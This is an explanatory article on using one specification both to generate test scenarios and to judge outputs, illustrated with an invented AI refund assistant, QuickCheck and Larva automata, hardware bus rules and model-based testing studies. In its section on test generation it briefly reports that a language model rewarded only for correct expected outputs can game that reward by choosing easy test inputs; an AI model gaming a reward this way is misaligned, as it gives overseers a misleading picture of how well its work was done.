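# Using One Specification Both to Generate Test Scenarios and to Judge AI Outputs

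## The parts of a test and what they can share

Specification-based testing checks a system against an explicit statement of how it should behave. The tester derives test scenarios from the statement, runs the system on them, and compares the results with the same statement. *A Taxonomy of Model-Based Testing* (Utting, Pretschner and Legeard, 2006) dates the idea to the early 1970s. Developers now also apply it to AI systems. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, turned the behaviour guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into test prompts and had language models grade the answers.

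The method saves work because the same specification is used to generate scenarios and judge outputs. But the specification may be incomplete or wrong. If it omits a case, the scenario writer has no reason to test that case, and the grader has no rule for failing an output that gets it wrong.

### A refund assistant

Consider an invented online shop that has put an AI assistant in charge of refunds. Customers write to the assistant in a chat window, and it can look up orders and send money through the shop's payment system. The managers have written a one-page policy with four rules:

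- A customer may return an item within 30 days.
- The refund goes to the card that paid for the order, and the cardholder gets a confirmation by e-mail.
- The refund may not exceed the amount paid.
- The assistant must check any date or price that a customer gives against the order record.

The policy has no rule for gifts. When somebody brings back a present, staff at the shop's counter have always known to give that person store credit and not tell the buyer, but nobody wrote this down. Such gaps are common. In *τ^τ-Bench*, a test of whether AI systems can build customer-service agents, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave some requirements out of the written records, because some of what a real business knows is never recorded. The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company's essay *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares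 it to a written constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases".

The *intended behaviour* is what the shop's people want, whether or not they have written it down. The *specification* is an explicit statement of how the system should behave. Here it is the one-page policy, but it could also be a formal model or a set of machine-readable rules. The *target* is the assistant, which software testers would call the system under test.

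The *generator* produces the test scenarios. It may be a person, a program or a model. In this shop, a language model reads the policy and writes imaginary customers, each with an order and a request. The *judge* decides whether the assistant handled each customer acceptably. Software testers call the judge an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle need not be a program. Howden's examples, in a 1981 passage reproduced on the testing blog DevelopSense, include tables, values worked out by hand and informal descriptions of requirements. A *monitor* is a judge that reviews the assistant's dealings with real customers, whom nobody chose as tests, once it is in service.

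### Why testers want one document for both jobs

A test consists of an input, a system to run it on, an output and a judge. Mughal and Bilal (2026) observe in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that the first three are usually easy to set up. For the refund assistant, a short script could produce ten thousand orders with random dates and prices, and a language model could write a complaint to go with each. Judging the outputs then requires knowing what the shop should do in each case. The difficulty of telling the right output from a wrong one for a given input is called the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues point out that decades of advances in generating inputs automatically did not make this problem easier. Without an automatic judge, a person has to check every output by hand.

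Finding good inputs and knowing the right outputs can also conflict. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that read a programming problem and write both the input and the expected output of each test. A useful test needs an input that makes faulty programs fail, but the right output for such an input may be hard to work out. If training rewards only correct outputs, the model can do well by choosing easy inputs; it "may simply ask itself easier questions". A generator for the refund assistant could get every expected output right by writing only scenarios in which the buyer returns undamaged goods on the third day.

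A specification helps both to generate scenarios and to judge outputs. The generator can use the 30-day rule to choose day 29 and day 31 as test cases, and the judge can use it to determine the right answer for each. Utting and colleagues describe using a formal model of a system for the same two purposes, and language-model pipelines use ordinary prose in a similar way. The main attraction is probably the labour saved, since nobody has to mark ten thousand conversations.

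The parts of a test also need to be consistent with each other. If the scenarios came from this year's policy and the verdicts from last year's, the assistant could fail for obeying the current rules. To avoid this, *CARE* (2026), which sets out a method for improving customer-service agents in commercial use, requires every component of a test case to refer to the same version of the operating procedure. If a component is missing, the method does not compile the case, whereas a less strict method might fill in a default.

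Tests derived from the policy are also quicker to update. Suppose the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. A hand-written test that requires a refund on day 20 is now wrong, and somebody has to find it. With derived tests, the tester edits one line of the policy and regenerates the tests that depend on it. This requires a record of which rule each test came from, which engineers call traceability. When the assistant fails a test, the manager can use the same record to see which rule the test was checking.

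### Document, interpretation, model

A generator and a judge that use "the same specification" can share the document, an interpretation of it, or the language model that applies it, and these lead to different mistakes. Part of this distinction already exists in software testing. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl's *Better Testing Through Oracle Selection* follows earlier work in splitting an oracle into the information that defines correct behaviour and the procedure that checks an output against that information. Mughal and Bilal draw a related distinction for language models. They treat "LLM as a judge" as the name of a mechanism that leaves open whether a verdict is justified by a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what the model learned in training.

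The missing gift rule is a defect in the policy document itself. If one tester uses the policy to write scenarios and another uses it to mark results, neither will find anything in it about gifts, even if the two have never met. Replacing either tester with a different language model doesn't add the missing rule.

Someone can misinterpret a document even when its wording allows the right reading. The policy's first rule allows returns within 30 days but gives no starting point. The managers mean 30 days from delivery. Suppose the engineer who sets up the tests assumes 30 days from the order and writes this in notes for both the generator and the judge. A customer whose parcel took two weeks to arrive asks for a refund 35 days after ordering, the assistant refuses, and the test records a pass. A judge working from the policy alone might have flagged that refusal, but this one follows the engineer's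 reading in the shared notes.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe how OpenAI tests its own models. Each test prompt has a short rubric that states what compliance means in that scenario, so people can inspect how the Model Spec has been interpreted. The grading model receives both the rubric and the full Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe also check the rubrics on sample answers that people have labelled. When the grader disagrees with a label, a reviewer works out whether the error lies in the rubric, the grader's interpretation of it, or the human label.

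Suppose the document is complete and everybody reads it correctly, but one language model both writes the scenarios and marks the results. If that model tends to treat whatever a customer writes as true, the customers it invents will mostly be honest, and as a judge it will accept "my parcel came last week" without checking the delivery record. The policy has a rule about checking the record, and a model without this tendency might well have tested it. Using a second model could therefore plausibly fix this mistake, though it would do little about the missing gift rule.

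The target may also come from the same source. The obvious way to build the refund assistant is to paste the policy into its instructions, and OpenAI uses its Model Spec for training as well as for evaluation and governance. When only the generator and the judge depend on the policy, the missing rule can hide a fault that the assistant may or may not have. An assistant trained on years of the counter staff's conversations, for example, might handle presents well. When the assistant depends on the policy too, the missing rule also helps cause the fault it hides. The check is then circular, meaning that its result depends on the assumption it should test.

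Utting and colleagues discuss an extreme form of this, in which engineers generate both a program and its tests from one formal model. They write that, in a sense, the system "is tested against itself". Shi and colleagues similarly object that when AI systems build a service agent and then write its tests from their own understanding of the business, they "encode their own blind spots" in the tests.

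### Four faults

A test exposes a fault only if the scenario triggers the fault and the judge detects it. Staats and colleagues state both conditions for conventional software, and either can fail without the other. Suppose the refund assistant has four faults.

A shop's refund policy has a time limit, but its AI assistant refunds items that arrived 45 days ago, past the limit, if the customer pleads hard enough. Because the policy includes the limit, the generator writes a scenario in which a pleading customer has missed it, and the judge applies the same limit to the assistant's response. The assistant fails the test, and the shop can fix the fault.

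The assistant also pays some refunds twice when the payment system is slow to respond. This can happen with any ordinary return, so the scenarios trigger it often. But the judge reads only the chat, which shows a single polite confirmation, while the second payment appears in the payment log. The policy contains the rule the assistant broke, and the judge would apply it if it could see the log.

Discount vouchers present the opposite problem. The assistant refunds the full list price to customers who paid less, and a judge with the policy and the payment log would catch this at once. But every customer in the scenarios paid full price by card, so the fault never occurs during testing. More varied scenarios would expose it.

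In a gift return, for example, a woman writes that she wants to return a kettle her brother gave her for her birthday. The assistant refunds the brother's card and emails him a confirmation. She has given up the kettle and received no credit, and he now knows that she didn't want it.

No rule in the policy would lead the generator to invent this woman. A language model might still produce her, because its training data includes text about returned presents, but the generator's instructions can rule her out. The scenario-writing prompt in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026) requires every customer-support scenario to be solvable using only the policy and tools supplied. This is sensible, because a scenario that the policy does not settle has no agreed answer to mark against, but it also steers the generator away from gaps in the policy.

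If such a scenario did slip in, the verdict would depend on how the judge treats a gap in the policy. A judge that reads the rule about the paying card literally would apply it to presents too, and would pass the assistant for following the policy. Another judge might regard gifts as outside the policy's scope. *Using Formal Specifications to Support Testing*, by Hierons, Bogdanov and colleagues, gives a formal treatment in which any behaviour outside the specification's scope is acceptable, so the assistant would pass again. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) contains a much stricter judge prompt, meant for auditing the expected answers in existing benchmarks, under which an act is a violation unless the policy states or necessarily implies it. This strictness makes matters worse here, because the assistant would still pass for refunding the paying card, which is in the policy, while an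 assistant that did what the shop wants and gave the woman store credit would fail for inventing a remedy.

The gift fault is a *shared blind spot*, a kind of fault that the generator fails to provoke and the judge fails to recognise for the same reason. Correcting only one of them does not reveal the fault. If a tester adds gift returns to the scenarios, the judge still passes the assistant's faulty responses. If the tester instead gives the judge a rule about gifts, the results don't change, because no scenario calls for the rule. Once the assistant is in service, real people will return gifts, but a monitor that works from the same policy will also miss the fault.

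### Consistent with the policy, wrong for the shop

A little notation shows how this affects the test score. Let T be the set of test scenarios, and let D(t) be 1 if the judge accepts what the assistant did in scenario t, and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of scenarios that the judge accepts:

score = (sum of D(t) over all t in T) / (number of scenarios in T)

Let F be the set of all situations in which a particular fault occurs. The fault lowers the score only if some scenario t is in both T and F and has D(t) = 0. For the gift fault, T and F share no scenarios, and even if they did, D would equal 1 for every situation in F. Once the shop has repaired the other three faults, the assistant can therefore score 100 per cent and still mishandle every returned gift.

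Such a score measures consistency with the specification. Hierons and colleagues describe this as the job of an oracle derived from a formal specification, and they treat whether the specification matches the customer's requirements as a separate issue. Measuring correctness against the intended behaviour would require a different judge. Barr and colleagues define it as the ground truth, G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and they accept that nobody can have it except in trivial cases. It serves as a standard for real judges. A judge D is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, so that D(t) = 1 implies G(t) = 1. It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, so that G(t) = 1 implies D(t) = 1. A judge that applies the refund policy literally is unsound because it accepts the payment to the brother's card. The strict judge is unsound for the same reason,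 and also incomplete because it rejects the store credit.

The word "specification" can mislead here. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses it to mean the true requirements of the software, as distinct from the possibly flawed version in a document. In that paper's scheme, the program, the tests and the oracle all derive from those true requirements. The shop's engineers don't have them, so they must work from one page with four rules and whatever they can find out by asking.

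Engineers distinguish verification, the work of building a system right, from validation, which Utting and colleagues say is concerned with building the right system. Scenarios and verdicts from a single policy can verify the refund assistant. Validating the policy requires knowledge that it doesn't contain, which somebody could get, for instance, by asking the staff at the counter what they do with presents.

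## One formal model as test generator and monitor

The shop's refund policy is a page of prose, and somebody has to interpret it to get test scenarios or verdicts from it. A formal model is a specification written in mathematical or programming notation, so a computer can derive both directly. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) calls a specification "executable as a test oracle" if a program can compute from it whether the system is allowed to behave in a given way.

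A formal model also lets us work out exactly which faults both the generator and the judge will miss. With a prose policy, those faults depend on how each reader interprets the text.

### What a QuickCheck automaton generates and what it fails

QuickCheck is a commercial tool that tests programs written in Erlang by running them on random inputs. To test sequences of function calls, an engineer gives it an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. *Combining Testing and Runtime Verification Techniques* (Falzon and Pace, 2012) explains how this one diagram is used both to generate tests and to judge the results. Each arrow is labelled with a function call, a precondition that must hold before QuickCheck may make the call, a postcondition that must hold afterwards, and an action that updates the test's own records.

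QuickCheck first walks through the diagram at random, taking only arrows whose preconditions hold, and the calls along its route become the test sequence. It then makes those calls on the real program while following the same route. After each call it checks the postcondition. If the postcondition is false, the test fails. Otherwise QuickCheck performs the action and makes the next call.

Falzon and Pace's example is a program that sends messages over channels and waits for acknowledgements. Its automaton has two states, in effect "open" and "closed", and four arrows. The count is the number of messages still awaiting an acknowledgement, and it starts at 0.

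| From | Precondition | Call | Postcondition | Action | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | always true | transmit | always true | add 1 to count | open |
| open | count above 0 | receive | no timeout | subtract 1 from count | open |
| open | count is 0 | close | always true | none | closed |
| closed | always true | receive | always false | none | closed |

QuickCheck can generate "transmit, receive" because the first call raises the count to 1, which satisfies the precondition of the second. The test fails if the receive call times out. QuickCheck can also generate "transmit, transmit, receive" and any longer mixture in which acknowledgements never outnumber messages. The last arrow expresses the rule that no acknowledgement may arrive after the channel closes. This arrow is rather odd as a test, because the tester itself makes the forbidden call and the run fails whatever the program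 does. It makes more sense for monitoring a system in use, where another part of the software may make that call.

Falzon and Pace define two sets of call sequences, which they call languages. For an automaton M and a program in a given starting state:

Testable(M) = all call sequences that M can follow from the start, including those that end in failure

Bad(M) = all call sequences that end in a failed postcondition

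Every bad sequence is therefore also testable, and QuickCheck relies on this. It generates testable sequences, which is easy, and looks for bad ones among them, because in general there is no efficient way to generate bad sequences directly.

The same fact determines what the tool can't find. After a transmit call the count is 1, so the precondition on close is false and no walk includes the sequence "transmit, close". If the real program hangs when it closes a channel with an acknowledgement outstanding, QuickCheck will miss the bug. Even if an engineer ran the two calls by hand, the automaton would have no postcondition to apply to the result, because the sequence is outside Testable(M) and therefore outside Bad(M). The generator and the monitor share this blind spot, as with the gift return at the refund desk, but here anyone with the diagram can list the excluded sequences, such as receiving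 before anything has been transmitted, transmitting on a closed channel, or closing a channel twice.

Preconditions are still useful. A function may not be required to work correctly when its caller breaks the rules, and random tests without preconditions would produce many such failures to sort through. Whether excluding these cases does harm depends on whether real callers satisfy the preconditions, and the automaton contains no information about that.

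### Converting the test model into a monitor

*Lifelong Verification of Software Systems*, by Colombo, Micallef and Pace, points out that developers have to simulate users before release, and that real users may behave completely differently. Engineers can observe that behavior by monitoring the live system. The rule to check is often the same before and after release. For example, the transfers within one financial transaction should add up to zero both in testing and at the bank. If engineers could turn the test model into a monitor, they would not have to write a second specification for the live system.

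Falzon and Pace do this for Larva, a tool that monitors programs as they run. A QuickCheck automaton makes calls, whereas a Larva automaton can only react to events in a program already running. It can react when the program enters a function and again when the program leaves it, so each completed call produces at least two events, and more if the function calls itself. Computing the factorial of 2 recursively generates six events, because the program enters the function with 2, 1 and then 0, and leaves those calls in reverse order.

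The monitor therefore has to match each function exit to its entry. Falzon and Pace wrap every function so that each call carries a fresh identifier. Matching by arguments would fail when a function calls itself with the same arguments, and counting open calls would fail when other processes are running the same function at the same time.

The conversion then puts an intermediate state in the middle of every arrow. For example, if the monitor is in the open state and the program enters receive with the count above 0, the monitor stores the call's identifier and moves to the intermediate state, where it ignores everything until that call exits. If the call didn't time out, the monitor subtracts 1 from the count and returns to the open state. If it did, the monitor moves to a "bad" state, which signals a violation.

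The monitor also has to handle events for which the automaton has no transition, such as the live program closing a channel while an acknowledgement is outstanding. Falzon and Pace send all such events to an "idle" state. Because they don't classify it as a bad state, the monitor raises no alarm.

They then prove that the monitor and the test model agree. The monitor catches any bad sequence that occurs in the live system, and QuickCheck would have failed every sequence the monitor flags, had it generated that sequence. Because of the second guarantee, the monitor can never leave the idle state and later report a violation, since QuickCheck could not have followed the program past the unexpected call. After one early close with a message in flight, the monitor therefore reports no violations for the rest of that sequence, even if a later receive call times out.

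The monitor improves on the tests only by observing testable sequences that the random walks happened to miss, including very long ones and ones that depend on unusual data. It still recognises only the kinds of fault that the automaton can. An easy improvement would be to log every move into the idle state. The log would show engineers when real use had gone outside the model, though not that anything had gone wrong.

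### The trial on Riak

Falzon and Pace tried the conversion on Riak, a distributed database in Erlang that keeps copies of each record on several machines. They wrote automata for the version stamps that Riak uses to decide which copy is newest, for storing and retrieving records, and for the protocol that collects acknowledgements when Riak writes a record. They also converted an automaton that came with Riak, to test the method on one they had not written themselves. They conclude that the approach is feasible and effective, but the trial mostly concerned the conversion and gives little idea of how many faults such monitors would find.

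Falzon and Pace met difficulties in using a test model as a monitor. The automaton for storing and retrieving records keeps a list of what the test has stored, and its postcondition requires every retrieved record to match that list. This works in a test because the test is the only user. In a live database, other processes store records too, and the monitor can't check those unless it watches every process that writes. The postcondition, read literally, would fail a correct retrieval of a record missing from the list. A fixed number can cause similar trouble. If the test model sets the required number of acknowledgements, the monitor will apply that number to live requests that specify another. Falzon and Pace recommend reading the number from the live call.

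The test of the write protocol supplied the acknowledgements itself, as many as the sending process expected, because the aim was to check the sender without involving the network. On a live system, the acknowledgements come from other machines, which may fail to send them. The monitor therefore encounters conditions that the generator never produced, and it can judge them using the automaton's postconditions about timeouts.

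Sharing one format also limited the judge. While QuickCheck plans a sequence, the program hasn't run yet, so the tool uses placeholders for the values that functions will return. An automaton can't inspect those placeholders when it updates its records. As a result, Falzon and Pace found that some properties were hard to write as QuickCheck automata, though they would have been very easy to write directly for Larva. Using a single source for both jobs may therefore produce a weaker judge than using two.

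### Conditions that suit checking but not generating

Testers often narrow their preconditions further to save effort, and Falzon and Pace warn that a monitor derived from such a model may be too weak. In a payments example from Colombo and colleagues, an engineer tests transfers of $1, assuming that if these work, so does every amount from $0.01 to $999.99. A monitor that followed this test literally would check only $1 transfers. Colombo and colleagues suggest that the engineer record the range in the test suite, so that the conversion can widen the monitor's check to match.

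Test generation can also require a narrower rule than verification does. Roehm, Gmehlich and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Examples of Formal Specifications for Test Case Generation*, discuss a controller at Bosch that moves a part to a demanded position while keeping its torque, or turning force, under a limit. If the limit drops suddenly while the part is moving, the torque must fall below the new limit plus 10 per cent in less than 10 milliseconds. A more general version of the rule leaves out the condition that the part is moving. But once the part has arrived, the controller applies almost no torque, so it satisfies the general rule whatever happens to the limit. Roehm and colleagues would use the general rule for verification and the narrower one for generating tests, because the narrower one selects only the interesting runs.

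Suppose the part takes half a second to arrive and then rests for 49.5 seconds before the next demand. If a generator lowers the limit at random moments, the part will be moving in about one run in a hundred. A controller that broke the rule in every one of those runs would still pass about 99 per cent of the tests. Engineers call a pass vacuous when the run never actually tests the rule.

The narrower rule would be a worse monitor than the general one. It doesn't apply to a part at rest, on the assumption that a controller at rest applies almost no torque. That is an assumption about the target, and a faulty controller might violate it, for instance by continuing to push after the part has arrived. The general rule would catch that controller the next time the limit dropped.

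The narrower rule is also harder to write and use. Its precondition depends on the part's position as well as the inputs, so a generator has to choose inputs that bring the controller into the right state at the right moment. Roehm and colleagues report that the tools of the time could not express this.

Another of their examples uses separate but synchronized automata to generate tests and judge outputs. The function under test should report a reading whenever a sensor signal has been stable for long enough. One automaton generates the signal, taking it through phases such as rising, unstable, stable and falling. When the stable phase has lasted long enough, the first automaton sends a label to the second, which then checks for a report once the signal falls. This keeps the judge simple, since it doesn't have to determine whether a signal was stable. However, the judge relies entirely on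 the generator's classification of stability, and it can't monitor a real sensor, which sends no labels.

Artho, Barringer and colleagues (2005), in *Combining test case generation and runtime verification*, let the test generator pass much more to the judge. Their target was a NASA rover controller, 35,000 lines of C++ that carry out plans of activities. For each plan, their generator also produces a set of properties that the rover should satisfy when it executes that plan. An observer program then checks the record of the run against them. Artho, Drusinksy and colleagues, in *Experiments with Test Case Generation and Runtime Analysis*, an earlier account of the work, put the arrangement in terms of two functions. Let execute(i) be the record of the program's run on input i, and let translate(i) be the set of properties that matter for that input. A well-behaved program satisfies this condition:

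for every input i and every property p in translate(i), execute(i) satisfies p

A rule for a particular plan can name the activities in that plan, so it is less likely to pass vacuously than a rule about all plans. Artho and colleagues also expected generating properties from an input to be easier than writing a specification that covers every input, although they call property generation the difficult step. They also tried the alternative on a spacecraft's fault protection system, writing universal properties by hand and using a small program to generate the inputs.

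In the rover work, the generator and the judge share less than in a QuickCheck automaton. The input model describes only which plans are valid, so it takes less work to write than a model of everything the rover should do. If it leaves out some kind of plan, the tests will miss that kind, but engineers could still apply the function translate to such a plan if it appeared in use, because translate works from the grammar of the plan language. Engineers have to produce the properties separately from the controller, a redundancy that Artho and colleagues consider laborious but necessary.

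### Rules for both sides of an interface

A precondition in a QuickCheck automaton restricts the caller, which is not tested. The relationship is more symmetrical between computer hardware components on a bus (a set of shared wires), because each component's outputs are the others' inputs.

Shimizu, Dill and Chou (2001), in *A Specification Methodology by a Collection of Compact Properties*, wrote the core of the protocol for Intel's Itanium processor bus as a collection of short rules. A typical rule in their style is that if the signals "trdy" and "stop" were both on in the previous cycle, "stop" must be on in this one. Each rule may restrict the signals of only one component, so a violation can always be traced to a single component.

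Because of this restriction, engineers can use the same rules both to generate inputs and to check outputs. When they test one component, a simulator stands in for the others. The rules about the other components limit what the simulator may send, and the rules about the component under test determine whether its replies are acceptable. In *Deriving a simulation input generator and a coverage metric*, Shimizu and Dill (2002) automatically created a simulation environment, a correctness checker and a measure of coverage from a single interface specification, and used them to verify a large input/output design from FLASH, a Stanford hardware project.

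Using the same rules to simulate a component and to check it gives engineers some chance of noticing mistakes in the rules. If a rule about component A is too strict, a simulator playing A never sends some legal signal, and nobody sees how component B would have handled it. But when the engineers test A itself, the checker wrongly fails it for sending that signal, and they have a false alarm to investigate. If a rule about A is missing, the checker overlooks A's misbehaviour, but a simulator playing A may misbehave in the same way, and B may fail as a result. This only helps if the engineers test both A and B, and if the designs of A and B don't contain the same mistake as the rules.

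Other fields have versions of the same reversal. In *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025), one grammar describes every party to a network protocol, so the test generator can act as the client or the server. *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2026) makes the role a setting in its scenario language, SCSL. Each scenario contains logical formulas about how a component should behave over time and a list of values that the test equipment may change, called the frame. If the frame is empty, the equipment only observes, and a violated formula is a test failure. Otherwise, the equipment changes the listed values to make the formulas true. In the paper's example, real rovers salvage goods from a hazardous area, and the command centre is simulated.

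Peleska and colleagues leave it to a separate validation activity to check whether a collection of such scenarios covers all relevant behaviour. They do not treat the collection as complete just because every scenario runs.

This is also how to read the coverage figure that Shimizu and Dill derive from a specification. Such a figure measures how much of the specification the tests have exercised. For rules of the "if this held before, then that must hold now" kind, a natural measure would be:

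coverage = (rules whose "if" part has been true in some test) / (rules in the specification)

A low coverage figure is useful because it points to rules that the tests haven't touched, and it would also reveal many vacuous passes. A high figure is much less informative. A rule missing from the specification is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so it can't lower the figure. A few tests may also be enough to reach 100 per cent. In the messaging automaton, the single sequence "transmit, receive, close, receive" uses all four arrows but never has two messages outstanding at once.

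Shimizu and colleagues looked for errors in the rules themselves. They used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to test whether the specification guaranteed properties the protocol should have. Someone who knows the protocol has to state these properties, because they aren't in the rules. Writing and checking the Itanium specification took two person-months and showed that a development version of the protocol could deadlock or miss phases of data transfer. Intel's protocol engineers then changed the protocol.

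### Building a generator from checkers

If a program can recognise an acceptable scenario, the simplest way to generate one is to produce candidates at random and keep those that the program accepts. Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2021), in *Any-horizon uniform random sampling and enumeration of constrained scenarios*, show how wasteful this can be and how to avoid it. They start from small machines called monitors, which here check the inputs to a simulation, not the target's outputs. Each monitor reads a scenario step by step and rejects it at the first illegal input. Several monitors can run in parallel, and an input is allowed only if all of them accept it.

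A scenario can obey every rule so far and still have no legal continuation. In one case study, the fuel controller of a petrol engine has four sensors that sometimes fail. Only one sensor may be faulty at a time, and a faulty pressure sensor takes at least 13 time units to recover. To focus on certain scenarios, the tester adds a rule requiring a speed sensor fault 9 to 11 units after every throttle sensor fault. Suppose the throttle sensor fails at time 0 and recovers by time 5, and the pressure sensor fails at time 6. Each step was legal, but the speed sensor now has to fail by time 11, while the pressure sensor will be faulty until at least time 19, so the scenario can't continue.

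Mancini and colleagues remove these dead ends before generating any scenarios. They call a state safe if some legal input leads from it to a safe state. Their program starts by marking every state as safe, then removes the mark from any state that has no legal input leading to a marked state. It repeats this second step until nothing changes. A generator that moves only between safe states never gets stuck, and it can still produce every scenario that can continue indefinitely.

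The program can then count scenarios. Let ext(x, k) be the number of ways to continue from state x for k more steps:

ext(x, 0) = 1

ext(x, k) = the sum of ext(x', k − 1) over all legal inputs, where x' is the state to which each input leads

With these counts, the program can number all scenarios of a given length and pick among them with equal probability. A random walk can favor some scenarios over others. If one opening move has a single continuation and another has 99, a walk that chooses evenly between the two moves will select the first move's only scenario half the time.

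In the fuel controller study, up to 91 per cent of the scenarios from a random walk would have been useless because they led to dead ends. This is the worst figure from three case studies, and it depends on which rules the tester combines. A generator that avoids these dead ends takes little time to build. The slowest to build, for a model of the Apollo lunar module's autopilot, took 837 seconds, less time than running 50 simulations of that model.

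A more efficient generator still relies on the assumptions in its checkers. The fuel controller shuts the engine down when two or more of its sensors fail, because it can no longer control the mixture of air and fuel. The checker for legal scenarios permits only one faulty sensor at a time, so no generated scenario can trigger the shutdown through a second sensor fault, and running more simulations would not reveal an error in that part of the controller. The assumption may well be right for the tests that Mancini and colleagues had in mind, but the shutdown needs to be tested separately.

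Removing dead ends may also hide a fault in the specification. Shimizu and colleagues search their bus rules for a very similar kind of state, one that the components can reach lawfully but that has no lawful next step, and treat it as evidence that the rules contradict each other. In the fuel example, discarding the dead end was sensible because it came from a rule that the tester added to concentrate on certain scenarios. If it had come from two genuine requirements, a generator that avoided it without reporting it would have hidden the contradiction.

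### Recognising a scenario in recorded data

Engineers who test self-driving cars have used one scenario description both to generate simulations and to search recordings of real traffic. Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenarios with some randomness. In an example from *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025), a car follows its lane and changes lane to avoid a stationary car ahead when the gap falls below a threshold, which Scenic draws at random between 1 and 15 metres. The program generates many different simulations, and Kim and colleagues also use it to query recordings. A recording matches if the program could have generated its opening scene and, given the recorded positions, the manoeuvres that the vehicles made. A recording that the program would rarely generate counts as much as a typical one. The recording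 may also contain vehicles or pedestrians that the program doesn't mention. A forerunner, *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021), handled only static scenes.

A match identifies a situation but does not show whether anyone drove well, so this use of the model differs from a QuickCheck postcondition. Engineers use it to check failures found in simulation, where artificial camera images may cause errors that real ones would not. They search for real footage of the same scenario and run the system on it to see whether it still fails. The search uses labels, such as positions and manoeuvres, rather than the images themselves, so a labelling error can produce a false match or hide a true one. If the search finds nothing, the failure remains unconfirmed, and the data may contain no example of that scenario.

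## When the system and its tests come from the same source

In most of the examples so far, people wrote the program separately from the model used to test it. In the extreme case that Utting and colleagues describe, engineers generate both the program and its tests from one formal model. This saves programming work, but the program and the expected outputs tend to agree whether or not the model is right. A similar problem arises when a language model reads a specification and writes both the program and its tests.

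### Why testing needs redundancy

Pretschner and Philipps (2005), in *Methodological Issues in Model-Based Testing*, argue that testing always involves some redundancy. The tester compares what a system does with what it should do, and the comparison is informative only if the two can differ.

Suppose the shop's engineers misread the 30-day rule and build a formal model that counts the days from the order instead of from delivery. If they generate both the refund program and its tests from this model, every test of the time limit will pass. If a programmer instead writes the program by hand and counts from delivery, some tests will fail. The failures don't show whether the program or the model is wrong, but they give somebody a reason to ask the managers about the rule.

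Redundancy costs money because somebody has to build the model and check that it describes what people want. If the model were as detailed as the program, checking it would take as much effort as checking the program directly. Pretschner and Philipps therefore want the model to be simpler than the system. In one of their examples, a model of a smart card leaves out the cryptography. When a test includes verifying a digital signature, the model outputs only an abstract value.

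A piece of software called a driver connects the simple model to the real card. It turns each of the model's abstract commands into one that the card can execute, and reduces the card's reply to the same level of detail as the model's output. If i is an input to the model and o is the model's output, the test passes when:

abstract(system(concretise(i))) = o

The test can't detect errors in anything the driver strips out. The smart card team accepted this and treated the cryptographic algorithms as a separate testing task.

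A model used to generate both the program and its tests can't leave out details the program needs, because a code generator can't supply information that isn't in the model. It can only expand shorthand, as a compiler turns one line of code into many machine instructions. Using one model for both purposes therefore removes the redundancy between the program and its tests, and makes the model harder to check.

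### Four arrangements of model and program

Pretschner and Philipps compare four ways to combine models, programs and tests. In the simplest, engineers generate both the program and the tests from the same model. Automatic verdicts then provide no evidence that the behaviour is right, so a person has to judge the outputs.

Running the tests can still expose a faulty code generator or wrong assumptions about the environment, meaning the hardware, the operating system and older software the program relies on. For example, the payment system might always reply within two seconds in the refund model, but a test of the generated program against the real payment system could show that it doesn't. Pretschner and Philipps expect this change of purpose to affect the choice of tests. In the shop, it would make sense to run many tests with slow or failed payments and few on the 30-day limit.

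Engineers can also write the program first and extract a model from it, by hand or with a tool. Any fault in the program is then likely to end up in the model, and the tests will treat it as correct. Pretschner and Philipps say that automatic verdicts then show only whether the assumptions made during extraction were valid. The tests can still be used later to detect when a new version behaves differently from the old one.

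Automatic verdicts become meaningful when programmers work from the specification and somebody else builds a model only for testing. Carmakers often work this way because they specify a device, have a supplier build it, and want to check the result. The more closely the programmers and modellers work together, the less redundancy there is. If the supplier's programmers ask the modellers what an unclear sentence means, both groups will adopt the same answer.

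The most expensive arrangement uses two separate models, one for development and one for testing. Engineers can generate code from the development model and still get meaningful verdicts from the simpler test model. Pretschner and Philipps say this arrangement seems optimal but note that nobody had yet verified its advantages empirically.

Even two separate models usually start from the same requirements. In the shop, they could expose a disagreement about when the 30 days begin, but not the missing gift rule.

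### Testing a car's network controller

Pretschner, Prenninger and colleagues (2005), in *One Evaluation of Model-Based Testing and its Automation*, used a model built only for testing to test a network controller for cars. The network connects devices such as a CD changer and a navigation system. The controller keeps a registry of available functions and their addresses, and answers requests from devices looking for one another.

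The researchers, some of whom worked at BMW, started with requirements written as message sequence charts, which are diagrams of example exchanges between devices. From these they built an executable model with 17 components and 104 transitions. The corresponding part of the implementation had 12,300 lines of C. The model was much simpler, partly because it left out the regular check that devices are still working and replaced physical time with symbolic events such as "timer expired".

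Building the model exposed 3 major inconsistencies, 7 omissions and 20 ambiguities in the charts before anyone ran a test. The researchers corrected the charts and gave them, but not the model, to an outside company, which wrote a software version of the controller.

The study then compared seven kinds of test suite. Testers used the model to help choose the inputs for some suites but not for others. The model supplied the expected outputs for every suite, so the study compares ways of generating tests while keeping the judge the same.

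| How the inputs were chosen | Tests | Distinct errors found |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, while simulating the model | 105 | 18 |
| By hand, adding tests from the corrected charts | 148 | 20 |
| Automatically from the model, aimed at particular functions | 990 | 23 |
| At random from the model | 600 | 15 |
| At random without the model | 450 | 8 |

Three suites of 43 to 61 tests each, which people wrote without the model, found roughly as many errors as the 600 random tests generated from the model.

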